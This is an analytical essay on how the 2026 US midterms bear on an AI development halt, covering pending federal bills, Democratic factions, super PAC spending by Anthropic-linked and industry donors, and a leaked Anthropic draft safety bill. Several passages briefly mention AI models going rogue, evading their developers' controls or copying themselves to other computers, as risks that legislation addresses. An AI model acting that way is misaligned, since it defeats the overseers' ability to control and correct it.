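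Abdul El-Sayed's victory in the Michigan Senate race is the midterm result that bears most directly on a halt. El-Sayed wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, and he called AI the most important issue of the election. But he explicitly tied the issue to jobs and affordability, so even his voters may have been thinking about their wages.

A ban on superintelligence would restrict companies less than a halt to frontier training, because they could keep improving their models until they approached the law's limit. A licensing law could halt training in practice if a regulator demanded strong evidence that a model was aligned before letting a company train a more powerful one, and nobody could supply that evidence. The effect of a licensing law would also depend heavily on what it required approval for. If it covered only public release, companies could still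 use an unreleased model to build its successor, which is the part of the race that worries many safety researchers most.

### The bills waiting for January

Hashim and Irwin (2026) described the main federal proposals in October, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provision | Position in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Federal rules for frontier AI, with preemption of state laws | Partly endorsed by a Republican committee chair; unacceptable to many Democrats |
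| Thune–Klobuchar bill | John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Still under negotiation | A long way from a deal |
| Beyer–Jacobs bill | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) | A standard-setting agency and an emergency switch to shut down models | Previewed at a conference |
| Cantwell framework | Maria Cantwell (Democrat) | Constant oversight of frontier models by government and independent experts | An outline for legislation |
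| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent) and Greg Casar (Democrat) | A ban on superintelligence | Gaining support from a radical starting point |

Sanders therefore has a bill to match the promise he made the day after Coxon's posts. Trahan has proposed a separate liability bill, which would matter to companies that believe lawsuits already give them enough reason to be careful.

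Any bill that the present Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would use their last weeks in control to push through a bill of their own, though Hashim and Irwin expected none of these proposals to pass in 2026. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee in the new Senate, so her framework is important even though it is unfinished.

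Preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same matter, may decide which bill survives. Beyer and Jacobs disliked the FRONTIER Act because of it, and Cantwell's framework doesn't mention it. The policy analyst Adam Thierer said there would be no compromise unless Cantwell got serious about preempting state rules for frontier models. Democrats need four Republicans to end a filibuster, and those Republicans may well ask for preemption. Democrats would then have to decide whether a national testing law was worth giving up the states' power to pass stricter ones.

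Hashim expects them to get a good deal. He predicts that early in 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act. He thinks it would set strict safety rules, require developers to test their strongest models and get approval for them, and override fewer state laws. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith are more cautious in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). They think the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

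Trump might sign such a bill. Hashim argues that Trump hates losing and may replace the advisers who led him into this defeat, and that AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has already endorsed a kill switch for models that "go rogue". But the accord that AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September gives Trump an alternative to legislation. It relies on company-run safeguards, external audits and board oversight. Franzen cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg, who rejects a coordinated slowdown, began the discussions and circulated some of the language.

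### A party without a plan

Democrats also have to agree with each other. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes progressives, led by Sanders, who favour moratoria and worker protections. Business-friendly Democrats tend to want milder measures, such as agreements that give communities a share of a data centre's benefits. They would pace advanced AI rather than ban it, which is close to Amodei's position.

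Other Democrats would start with rules that most people already accept, such as making California's and New York's disclosure requirements national. Another group has adopted the AI safety lobby's demands for independent audits of frontier models and tighter limits on chip exports. Many members have no settled view. One party insider told Irwin and colleagues, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark."

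Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, will have to manage these groups. He already faced complaints in January that the leaders of his new AI policy commission were too close to large technology companies, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). The party's possible presidential candidates have been cautious too. For *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, Axios (2026) asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported Sanders's call for AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control", and only one answered directly.

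They responded that way, or avoided responding, in August, before Coxon's resignation and the election. Some may be bolder now. But a halt would need almost every Senate Democrat and several Republicans, and no bloc in either party appears to have committed to one.

The parties' lawmakers disagree about data centres more than their voters do. Newsweek scored lawmakers from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but differed sharply on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Yet Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School said in a webinar covered by Mills that the two parties' voters differed little in places restricting data centres. Congress may therefore find it easier to negotiate a safety law than data centre limits, which voters demanded more clearly.

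### A mandate or a backlash?

People who see a mandate can cite the size of the victory and how quickly the policy debate has moved. Irwin and colleagues think bans on superintelligence and data centres, and liability for developers, could now get serious consideration. Casar called the results an early tremor of a much bigger earthquake. On this reading, voters already want AI companies reined in, and a few well-publicised hearings could turn that into support for a pause. Legislators wouldn't need most voters to rank AI first, because a small group that cares intensely can decide close races, as the gun safety and abortion movements have shown.

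The opposing reading is that voters were angry about electricity bills, jobs and a government that seemed to serve the rich, and directed that anger at AI companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters were angry more about a world spinning out of their control than about any one thing AI had done. He warned against treating local opposition to data centres as a national mandate, because some places want the investment. Congress could satisfy much of this anger by making AI companies pay for their own power and helping workers who lose their jobs, while still leaving every frontier developer free to continue racing.

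Newton's position is between the two. He thinks Democrats won a strong mandate against something, including the possibility that AI might kill people, but he sees no agreement about what to do instead. Congress was furious with social media companies for about four years from 2018 but produced only a TikTok ban that nobody enforced. State attorneys general and juries achieved more, including a roughly $17 billion settlement with Meta. That is a bad precedent for people who need Congress to act within two years, and lawsuits filed after the harm is done would do little to prevent extinction.

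The backlash reading seems to fit the evidence about voters better, but the election may still have changed the strategy debate. Legislators often do things that voters didn't specifically ask for, and the new Congress will have more members who take AI risk seriously.

Some invented probabilities illustrate how much the election could have changed. Suppose that beforehand a law halting frontier training had a 5 per cent chance of passing the House, then a 10 per cent chance of passing the Senate and a 10 per cent chance of getting past Trump, or 0.05 per cent overall. If the election raised those figures to 20, 25 and 20 per cent, the overall chance is now 1 per cent. A halt would be 20 times as likely as before but would still almost certainly not happen. A law requiring testing and approval might have chances of 90, 50 and 40 per cent at the same steps, or 18 per cent overall, though Hashim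 would presumably put the overall chance much higher.

The global pause that Alexander calls Plan A would require China to stop too, so even a successful American halt wouldn't achieve it. The president conducts negotiations with China, and the midterms didn't change who is president. In the earlier calculation that favoured Alexander, stopping became the better choice only if a global pause was more than 55 per cent likely without it. The midterm results don't bring the odds close to that.

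The election has made an outcome between a pause and an unrestricted race more plausible, the possibility Mowshowitz accused Alexander of leaving out. If Congress required approval before a company could use a powerful new model to build the next one, it could impose something like Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait on every American developer. The companies wouldn't have to trust each other or worry about antitrust law. A careful company would gain time for alignment without losing its place to a domestic rival, which should appeal to supporters of Plan C. People who want a stop could support the same law, because a regulator that can delay a model by 90 days could later refuse to approve it at all.

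Committees will probably write the first versions of such a law early in 2027, so an Anthropic or OpenAI researcher who speaks out in the next few months may have more influence than Coxon had in September, when no committee with the votes to act was waiting to hear from him. Researchers don't have to resign to testify, though those who fear being fired for talking to outsiders may find it easier after leaving.

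## What Anthropic-linked money did in the midterms

Before the election, Dario Amodei and several Anthropic researchers spent their own money trying to change who sits in Congress. The company gave far more, $40 million, but barred the recipient from using it on elections, so only the personal gifts could pay for campaign advertisements.

### From a donor to an advertisement

Most of the money went to Public First, a network consisting of the nonprofit Public First Action and three allied super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Jobs and Democracy, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, backs Democrats. Defending Our Values, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, backs Republicans. The third, also called Public First, is bipartisan and mostly passes money to the other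 two. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that it had spent nothing directly on candidates by 2 December.

The public learns different things at each step.

| Step | What becomes public |
|---|---|
| A donor gives to the nonprofit | The nonprofit's total income for the year, but not the donor's name |
| The nonprofit gives to a super PAC | The nonprofit's name and the amount |
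| A person gives directly to a super PAC | The person's name, employer and gift |
| The super PAC buys an advertisement | The payee, the cost and the candidate it supports or opposes, within a day or two |

The advertisement is the best-documented step. In February, Think Big, a super PAC on the industry side, reported spending $124,722.22 on digital advertising against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York (*24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, 2026). The money went to Lantern Production Consultants in Sparks, Nevada. Voters can't learn much from a consultancy's name about who made an advertisement or where it ran. In May, Campaign Legal Center (2026), a campaign finance watchdog, filed a complaint alleging that Think Big and its sister committee, American Mission, were unlawfully hiding who really received their money.

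Nonprofits can also bypass super PACs and run "issue ads" that name a candidate and discuss their record on AI. According to NOTUS, nonprofits whose ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat" only have to tell the tax authorities once a year how much they raised. A count of election spending can miss these ads completely.

In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that many never mentioned AI. In Texas, Public First's super PACs promoted the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred, changing their tone on Trump to suit the audience. The industry network did the same, praising one candidate as a "MAGA warrior" and another for fighting MAGA. A candidate who wins with the help of such advertisements has no particular mandate on AI.

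### Three kinds of Anthropic-linked money

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Many people had expected the first gift to pay for political advertisements, until Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed the restriction.

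Koltai found in federal filings that the nonprofit passed $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to the Public First super PAC. If it kept to Anthropic's terms, all $24.3 million came from other donors, whom it doesn't have to name. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) came out three weeks before Anthropic's second gift, so about $60 million of that total must have come from other donors.

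A gift restricted to other uses can still help an election campaign by freeing up money. Suppose a nonprofit has $20 million in unrestricted donations and wants to spend $20 million on public education and anything left over on elections. Education would use up all its money. If a company then gives it $20 million for education alone, it can spend the unrestricted $20 million on elections. It is unclear whether Anthropic's gifts had this effect. Public First Action seems to have raised more from other donors than it passed to its super PACs, so it may not have needed Anthropic's gifts to free up money for them, unless the other donors also restricted their gifts.

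The personal gifts are easier to follow. Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC on 4 May. The gift became public in July, when *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported it. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists five other Anthropic employees who gave to the same super PAC: Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000), Jan Leike ($400,000), Nicholas Joseph ($250,000) and Adam Jermyn ($5,000). It gives their jobs as technical staff or research scientist, without showing which of them helped found the company. Leike also gave $100,000 to each of the two party-specific super PACs, and Lofgren gave $5,000 to the Republican one.

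| Source | Amount | Recipient | Could it pay for election advertisements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $40 million | Public First Action | No |
| Dario Amodei | $1 million | Public First super PAC | Yes |
| Other Anthropic staff | At least $2.36 million | The three super PACs | Yes |

The two party-specific super PACs spent $26.4 million for or against candidates. The gifts from Amodei and the staff came to about $3.4 million, roughly an eighth of that. Most of the rest came from the nonprofit's unnamed donors.

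Anthropic employees can also give through AnthroPAC, which the company set up in April to donate to candidates from both parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) notes that federal law caps each employee's contribution to the PAC at $5,000 a year. Lofgren's largest gift to Public First was about 200 times that limit.

There is no sign that Anthropic funds Guardrails Alliance or Tomorrow Together, two other groups often counted on the same side. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) traces Guardrails Alliance's money to AI industry workers and two organisations of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Gage associates the two groups with tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. Some Guardrails donors may work at Anthropic, but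 that wouldn't make it Anthropic's group, just as Google employees' gifts to Public First don't make that group Google's.

### The money on the other side

Leading the Future, the network that includes Think Big and American Mission, started in August 2025. It wants lighter regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them.

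Published estimates of how much the network raised vary widely. In April the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Koltai puts its main backers' contributions at $125 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* shows only $75.1 million raised by the lead super PAC, and this lower figure fits the other accounts better. The lead super PAC had paid out about $52 million by early November, which would leave it $23 million, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network finished with just over $20 million. If it had received $125 million, it should have had about $73 million left. The larger totals may include pledges, or money for Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't name its donors.

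Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a promised $25 million donation after OpenAI staff objected. An aide to the investor Ron Conway, another donor, said Conway regretted giving anything. The lead super PAC reported no new donations between July and September.

Its newest super PAC, Building the Future, shows that disclosure can come after the vote. It had reported no donations by 30 September. It began running advertisements in mid-October and spent $2.5 million on a Senate race in South Carolina. On 1 December, four weeks after the vote, Transformer still listed no donors for it.

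### Which side spent more?

Public First says it spent more than $63 million. Gage, using Transformer's tracker, counts $44.4 million for all the safety and populist super PACs combined, and $27.9 million for the industry side. The $63 million can't be part of the $44.4 million, so the two figures must measure different things.

| Figure | Who spent it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Over $63 million | The Public First network | Everything it says it spent, presumably including public education |
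| $26.4 million | Public First's super PACs, to 1 December | Direct spending for or against federal candidates |
| $44.4 million | All safety and populist super PACs, to 6 November | The same kind of direct spending |
| $27.9 million | Industry super PACs, to 6 November | The same kind of direct spending |
| $37.6 million | Leading the Future, in a later count | The same kind of direct spending |

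About $37 million of what Public First says it spent therefore doesn't appear in its super PACs' direct spending. Part of it probably went to public education and policy work, the only things Anthropic's $40 million could pay for. Another part went to super PACs run by others, including $3 million in October to one supporting Scott Wiener in California, on top of earlier gifts. Spending on state races wouldn't appear either, because Transformer's *About This Tracker* covers only federal elections. Nobody outside the network can check the $63 million, since the nonprofit doesn't have to publish what it spends.

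Transfers within a network can also inflate spending totals. Public First's three super PACs reported spending a combined $32.3 million by 30 September, but that includes $4.35 million the bipartisan PAC gave to the other two, so the total counts that money twice.

Gage's count of $27.9 million for the industry looks too low. Hashim and Irwin had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million in mid-October, three weeks earlier, and Citation Needed later counted $37.6 million. Late filings explain some of the difference. Gage found $3.2 million in federal records for the South Carolina race, and Citation Needed later reported $5.2 million. If the industry total was $37.6 million, the safety and populist side still spent more on candidates, but by about 18 per cent rather than almost 60.

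Donation totals differ from spending totals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits on both sides. The fundraising totals used here for Public First's super PACs stop at 30 September. Super PACs had to file their post-election reports by 3 December, which should make the last weeks of the campaign clearer.

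### Alex Bores and the New York primary

More than half of the Public First super PACs' direct spending went to Alex Bores, who lost the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI.

Think Big, on the industry side, attacked first and had spent $1.2 million against Bores by mid-February. By 4 June, according to Transformer, it had spent $4.2 million, and Jobs and Democracy had spent $3 million supporting him. By the end of the race, Think Big had spent $8.2 million and Jobs and Democracy had spent $15 million, including $12 million in the 19 days before the vote on 23 June.

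Some of that late money can be traced to Anthropic's staff. Lofgren and Leike gave to the Public First super PAC on 8 June, Joseph on 10 June and Kravec on 11 June, for a total of $2.15 million. On 12 June, Public First sent $2 million to Jobs and Democracy, which spent 81 per cent of its money that year on Bores. The dates make it very likely that these gifts helped pay for his advertisements, but they would cover only about a sixth of the late surge. Public First Action gave Jobs and Democracy nearly $10 million in the same quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The public can't identify the donors of that money.

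Bores's own campaign had also received 56 contributions from Anthropic employees by 4 June, worth $186,000, along with smaller sums from staff at Google and OpenAI. Two more super PACs supported him: You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and Dream NYC, whose donors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Spending by these two PACs probably explains why Fortune (2026) gives a total of $27 million for the race, more than the $23.2 million that Think Big and Jobs and Democracy spent between them.

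Micah Lasher won, and Bores came second. Fortune notes that no AI company had spent much to elect Lasher, who told both sides in his victory speech, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The industry network spent $8.2 million and still got a likely supporter of the laws it opposes. Public First would probably have had a vote for AI safety law from this district even if it had spent nothing.

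The advertisements' effect on the vote is much harder to determine. Think Big's attacks may have cost Bores the race, or he may have been losing anyway. Jobs and Democracy's $15 million may have made it closer, or put off voters who disliked seeing AI money in a local primary. The result is consistent with all of these possibilities. Outspending the other side by almost two to one was not enough to win Bores the race.

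Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, suggests that the New York primary also forced the industry to keep a lower profile, though by then voters had plenty of other reasons to distrust it. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

### Winning and causing a win

Public First backed 17 congressional candidates, 10 of whom won. Its Democrats did well in the general election, where the winners included Wiener, Rutinel, Brian Poindexter in Ohio and Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania. Most of its Republicans lost, although Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his seat.

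All six candidates Tomorrow Together opposed lost, as did all five of Guardrails Alliance's general-election targets. Gage counts this as 11 for 11, but both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were only ten targets. At least nine of the ten were Republicans running in a year that strongly favored Democrats, who took dozens of House seats.

Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive general-election races. The largest was the South Carolina Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham against Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called Graham "Data Center Darline". The network's wins came mostly in safe seats.

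A super PAC can get a high win rate just by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, on which Leading the Future modelled itself, claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates out the races where Fairshake's candidate was already a clear or likely favourite. Fairshake won all 74 of those but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, and about half its money went to candidates who lost.

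A hypothetical example shows how misleading a win rate can be. One super PAC backs ten candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning, and its advertisements don't change those chances. It can expect 9.5 wins, none of which it caused. Another backs ten candidates who each have a 30 per cent chance and raises that to 40 per cent. It can expect four wins, one more than its candidates could expect without its help.

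Early primary results had the same problem. An article reposted on Rep. Ted Lieu's website reported that 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won, with two still to face voters, and that every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores. But Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that some of these races were never close. American Mission spent $747,550 on Chris Gober, who won a Texas primary without a run-off. The money may have got Gober past 50 per cent, but you would need to know how the race stood beforehand to tell.

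Public First's results suggest that party mattered more than money in November. Defending Our Values spent $4.2 million supporting four Republicans who lost: De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Alexandra Mealer and Scott Singer. Jobs and Democracy spent about $830,000 supporting Poindexter and Brooks, who won. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of the $4.2 million was probably spent on the Republicans' primaries, which they won.

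Advertising may well have more effect in a primary, where voters can't choose by party and often know little about the candidates. White's figures for cryptocurrency money fit this. The industry's super PACs spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and run-offs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners, while Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general-election races. But the super PACs may also have been better at picking winners in primaries than in November.

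Singer's campaign in Florida's 25th district shows how a primary victory can make a spending record look better than it is. Defending Our Values spent $857,000 supporting Singer and another $740,000 against a Republican rival, Daniel Franzese. Singer won the nomination, then lost to the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who received about $310,000 of support from the industry side, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026).

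## How Anthropic's money bears on the choice of strategy

Anthropic-linked money could affect what people worried about AI ask Congress to do, even though it is hard to show that the money decided any midterm race. Supporters of keeping Anthropic ahead think its commercial success helps fund campaigns for laws that would slow every developer. Advocates of halting AI development worry that the money steers the safety movement towards rules a leading company would accept. Opponents of regulation, including David Sacks, the venture capitalist whom Trump made White House AI czar, allege that Anthropic wants rules that burden its rivals.

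One way to test these claims is to look at what Anthropic asked for when it wrote a law itself.

### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess frontier developers and their models periodically. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of disaster would have 72 hours to report it.

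Commerce could then try to block the model, but only in extreme cases. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) reports a threshold of a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. July's attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and probably cost far less than $1 billion, so under this draft Commerce could have blocked OpenAI's models only by showing that much worse harm was imminent.

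The draft has much in common with the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. But in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker overall.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required, but they could certify themselves | Required, with standards or licensing for the evaluators |
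| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Overridden | Overridden |
| State laws on child safety | Kept | Kept |
| State orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk | Specifically ruled out | Not specifically ruled out |
| Company security, failed containment, automated AI research | Stronger provisions | Weaker provisions |

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A developer would pay whichever evaluator it chose, and could choose one who wants two weeks and a slide deck over one who wants 11 weeks and unredacted documents.

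To block a model, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that nothing requires the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thinks the draft would probably make such an order harder to get than it is under existing law.

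The draft would never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. It would also override the state laws, so only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. That is a strange design for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI systems might be building their successors without human help next year.

Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, because the federal government had used improvised powers to restrict its Fable 5 model in June. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it fears the government being unable to enforce them against everyone. The draft fits that description, but it would also have protected OpenAI, Google and xAI from the same kind of order.

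### Calvin, Amodei and the retreat

Calvin put the draft on a public list of nine things that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic is. The list also included an in-house chip team, huge spending on computing power to speed up AI research, and a "frontier compliance framework" that he considers a weaker alternative to the company's scaling policy. He objects that the framework has no binding rules on models used only inside the company, where those models may be building the next ones.

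Amodei replied at length in October. According to Mowshowitz's summary, he called the chips and computing power ordinary business, defended the framework as necessary flexibility, and agreed the company could have handled the draft better. He also welcomed the criticism, saying something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't get it almost every day.

Anthropic's description of its draft bill changed a good deal over seven weeks. At first a spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised changes after safety advocates attacked the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an explanation from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs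 team. He said the draft put the company's existing policy framework into bill language because policymakers had asked to see it, and did not include everything the company wanted. He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut a model down.

On 7 December Amodei went further in a reply to a critic, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026) translates in full into Chinese. He wrote that he had not read the draft because it was never a serious attempt to pass a bill. He took responsibility for two mistakes: letting staff package the text so that it looked complete, and letting it override too much state law. He now wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed.

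The claim that the draft was hurried is believable, since Cimino had said much the same in October, but it fits less well with the spokesperson's statement that Congress should act on these policies. Amodei also says Anthropic played a key role in passing the strongest AI law in the country, in Illinois. If he means SB 315, his company's draft would have undone its own best achievement. That looks more like poor coordination than a plan, but it isn't very reassuring, because the draft favoured the company when its chief executive wasn't reading it.

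Part of the dispute remains because Amodei still defends the role of the courts. He argues that an agency with blanket power to block models may become lax, since nobody forces it to justify what it approves, and that an agency that has to explain itself to a judge tends to be more rigorous. Mowshowitz thinks the government must be able to take a model down first and argue about it later. He notes that even under workplace safety law, officials can get a temporary court order against an imminent danger without notifying the employer.

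Amodei's point is good for routine approvals, where an agency has months to decide, but much weaker in an emergency, when a model might copy itself to other computers before lawyers finish the paperwork. A law could allow an immediate halt that lapses after a few days unless a court confirms it, which is close to what Mowshowitz wants.

### Does leading the race pay for better laws?

The best evidence that commercial success helps comes from Amodei's account of the California bill SB 1047. In 2024 Anthropic had about 500 employees and did not count as a large company. Amodei concluded that the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive, and all of them hated it. He says he spent hours a day for several weeks drafting alternative versions and trying to persuade the industry, but failed. After Anthropic published a cautiously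 supportive letter, he also phoned the governor, who still vetoed the bill. Amodei's account partly answers Mikhail Samin's allegation that the company mostly failed to support the bill, though the support came late and after amendments that Anthropic had requested.

A year later California passed SB 53. Amodei says this made it possible to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Anthropic was much bigger by then, which is consistent with the idea that larger companies have more influence.

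But the state senator who wrote SB 53 says he had to weaken it until a large company other than Anthropic would at least stay neutral. Despite Anthropic's success, its rivals could still block the bill. If OpenAI and Google can still weaken a state transparency law, Anthropic would need much more influence to get a law that makes them wait 90 days between models.

It also isn't clear why the company would have to be ahead. The $40 million it gave Public First is about 0.05 per cent of what it raised by selling shares, and a profitable company in third place could also afford that. Legislators may listen more carefully to the leader, but Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that his approach still works to some extent from behind. This argument therefore gives good reasons to want a rich, respected company lobbying for safety, but the reasons it gives for wanting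 that company three months ahead are rather weaker.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. A leaked draft of a Trump executive order, quoted in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, made the same accusation against the people behind state AI laws, blaming a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Reason had made a more traditional version of the argument earlier that year, when Amodei opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, warning that Anthropic would face less competition if he succeeded.

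In some industries, regulation does burden small companies more than large ones. A rule that costs every company $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company that brings in $10 billion, but 10% from one that brings in $100 million. SB 53, however, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up escapes most of them. The cost falls mainly on OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can afford a compliance department as easily as Anthropic can.

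The leaked draft also fits poorly with Sacks's version. A company trying to burden its rivals would ask for expensive tests and strict licences, but Anthropic's draft had cheap audits and required a court hearing before the government could block anything. It looks more like another kind of capture, in which an industry accepts mild federal rules in exchange for relief from stricter state ones, and every large developer would have gained from that. Sacks is badly placed to object, because the purpose of the executive order was to get rid of state AI laws.

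Anthropic's record on preemption doesn't settle much either. In May 2025 it was lobbying Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Its later draft would have overridden state laws, and Amodei has since backed away from that. A critic can call each position self-serving by arguing that a patchwork of state laws hurts smaller rivals and a single federal law protects Anthropic. If the charge fits whatever the company does, none of these episodes is evidence for it.

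Amodei says he read public choice economics, the field that studies such problems, while working on SB 1047, and decided that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes basically no sense. But he accepts that Anthropic isn't free of bias.

Amodei's proposed waiting period will be a harder test. It would most hinder the companies that rely most on AI for research, and according to Calvin's list, Claude now leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI development tasks. Investors pushed the shares up on the day Amodei proposed the rule. They may expect it to hurt rivals, or expect Congress never to pass it. If a serious bill appears and Anthropic lobbies for exemptions, the charge of regulatory capture will be much more plausible.

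### Has the money moved anyone away from a stop?

When Anthropic announced its first gift in February, it said Public First would work for transparency from frontier developers, a federal framework that doesn't override state laws unless it is stronger, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules against AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks. The list doesn't include a halt to frontier training, so every frontier developer could continue training even if Congress enacted the whole platform. Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, the network's best-known beneficiaries, made their names with transparency laws.

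This shows what Anthropic was willing to pay for, but not whether the money changed anyone's mind. Public First's leaders may have wanted these policies anyway, and Anthropic presumably chose the network because it already agreed with them.

Recipients have also opposed what Anthropic wanted. Hashim links to Bores among the critics of the leaked draft, although Bores's campaign had taken dozens of contributions from Anthropic staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, had already fought preemption in the summer. It ran advertisements against Trahan over an early version of the FRONTIER Act, months before people learned that Anthropic's draft would override the same state laws. These disputes are decent evidence that recipients are independent of Anthropic on preemption, but they provide no evidence about a pause, since neither Bores nor the group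 was asking for one.

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, says the advertisements ignored the bill's safety merits and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one ended with images of a vigil for dead children. He says he liked the bill, and that the safety groups rejected it because they expected a better deal later and had allied themselves with labour unions, child safety groups and populists who would never trade state laws for rules on frontier AI. If he is right, Public First's allies restrict what it can accept at least as much as its donors do.

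Leicht argues more broadly that safety money has political drawbacks. When it goes through a few visible organisations, opponents know whom to attack and can often cancel out a large sum with a much smaller one. The two sides fight over the same districts because each wants to deny the other a win to boast about. In his view, this made candidates avoid AI altogether, and party leaders in Congress encouraged members not to take a position.

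That was a fair description of the summer, but by November House Democrats were campaigning on AI in many of their key races. Candidates were evidently no longer nervous about discussing AI, at least when the subject was data centres, which are a safer topic than superintelligence. His point about counterspending fits the Bores primary, the example he uses.

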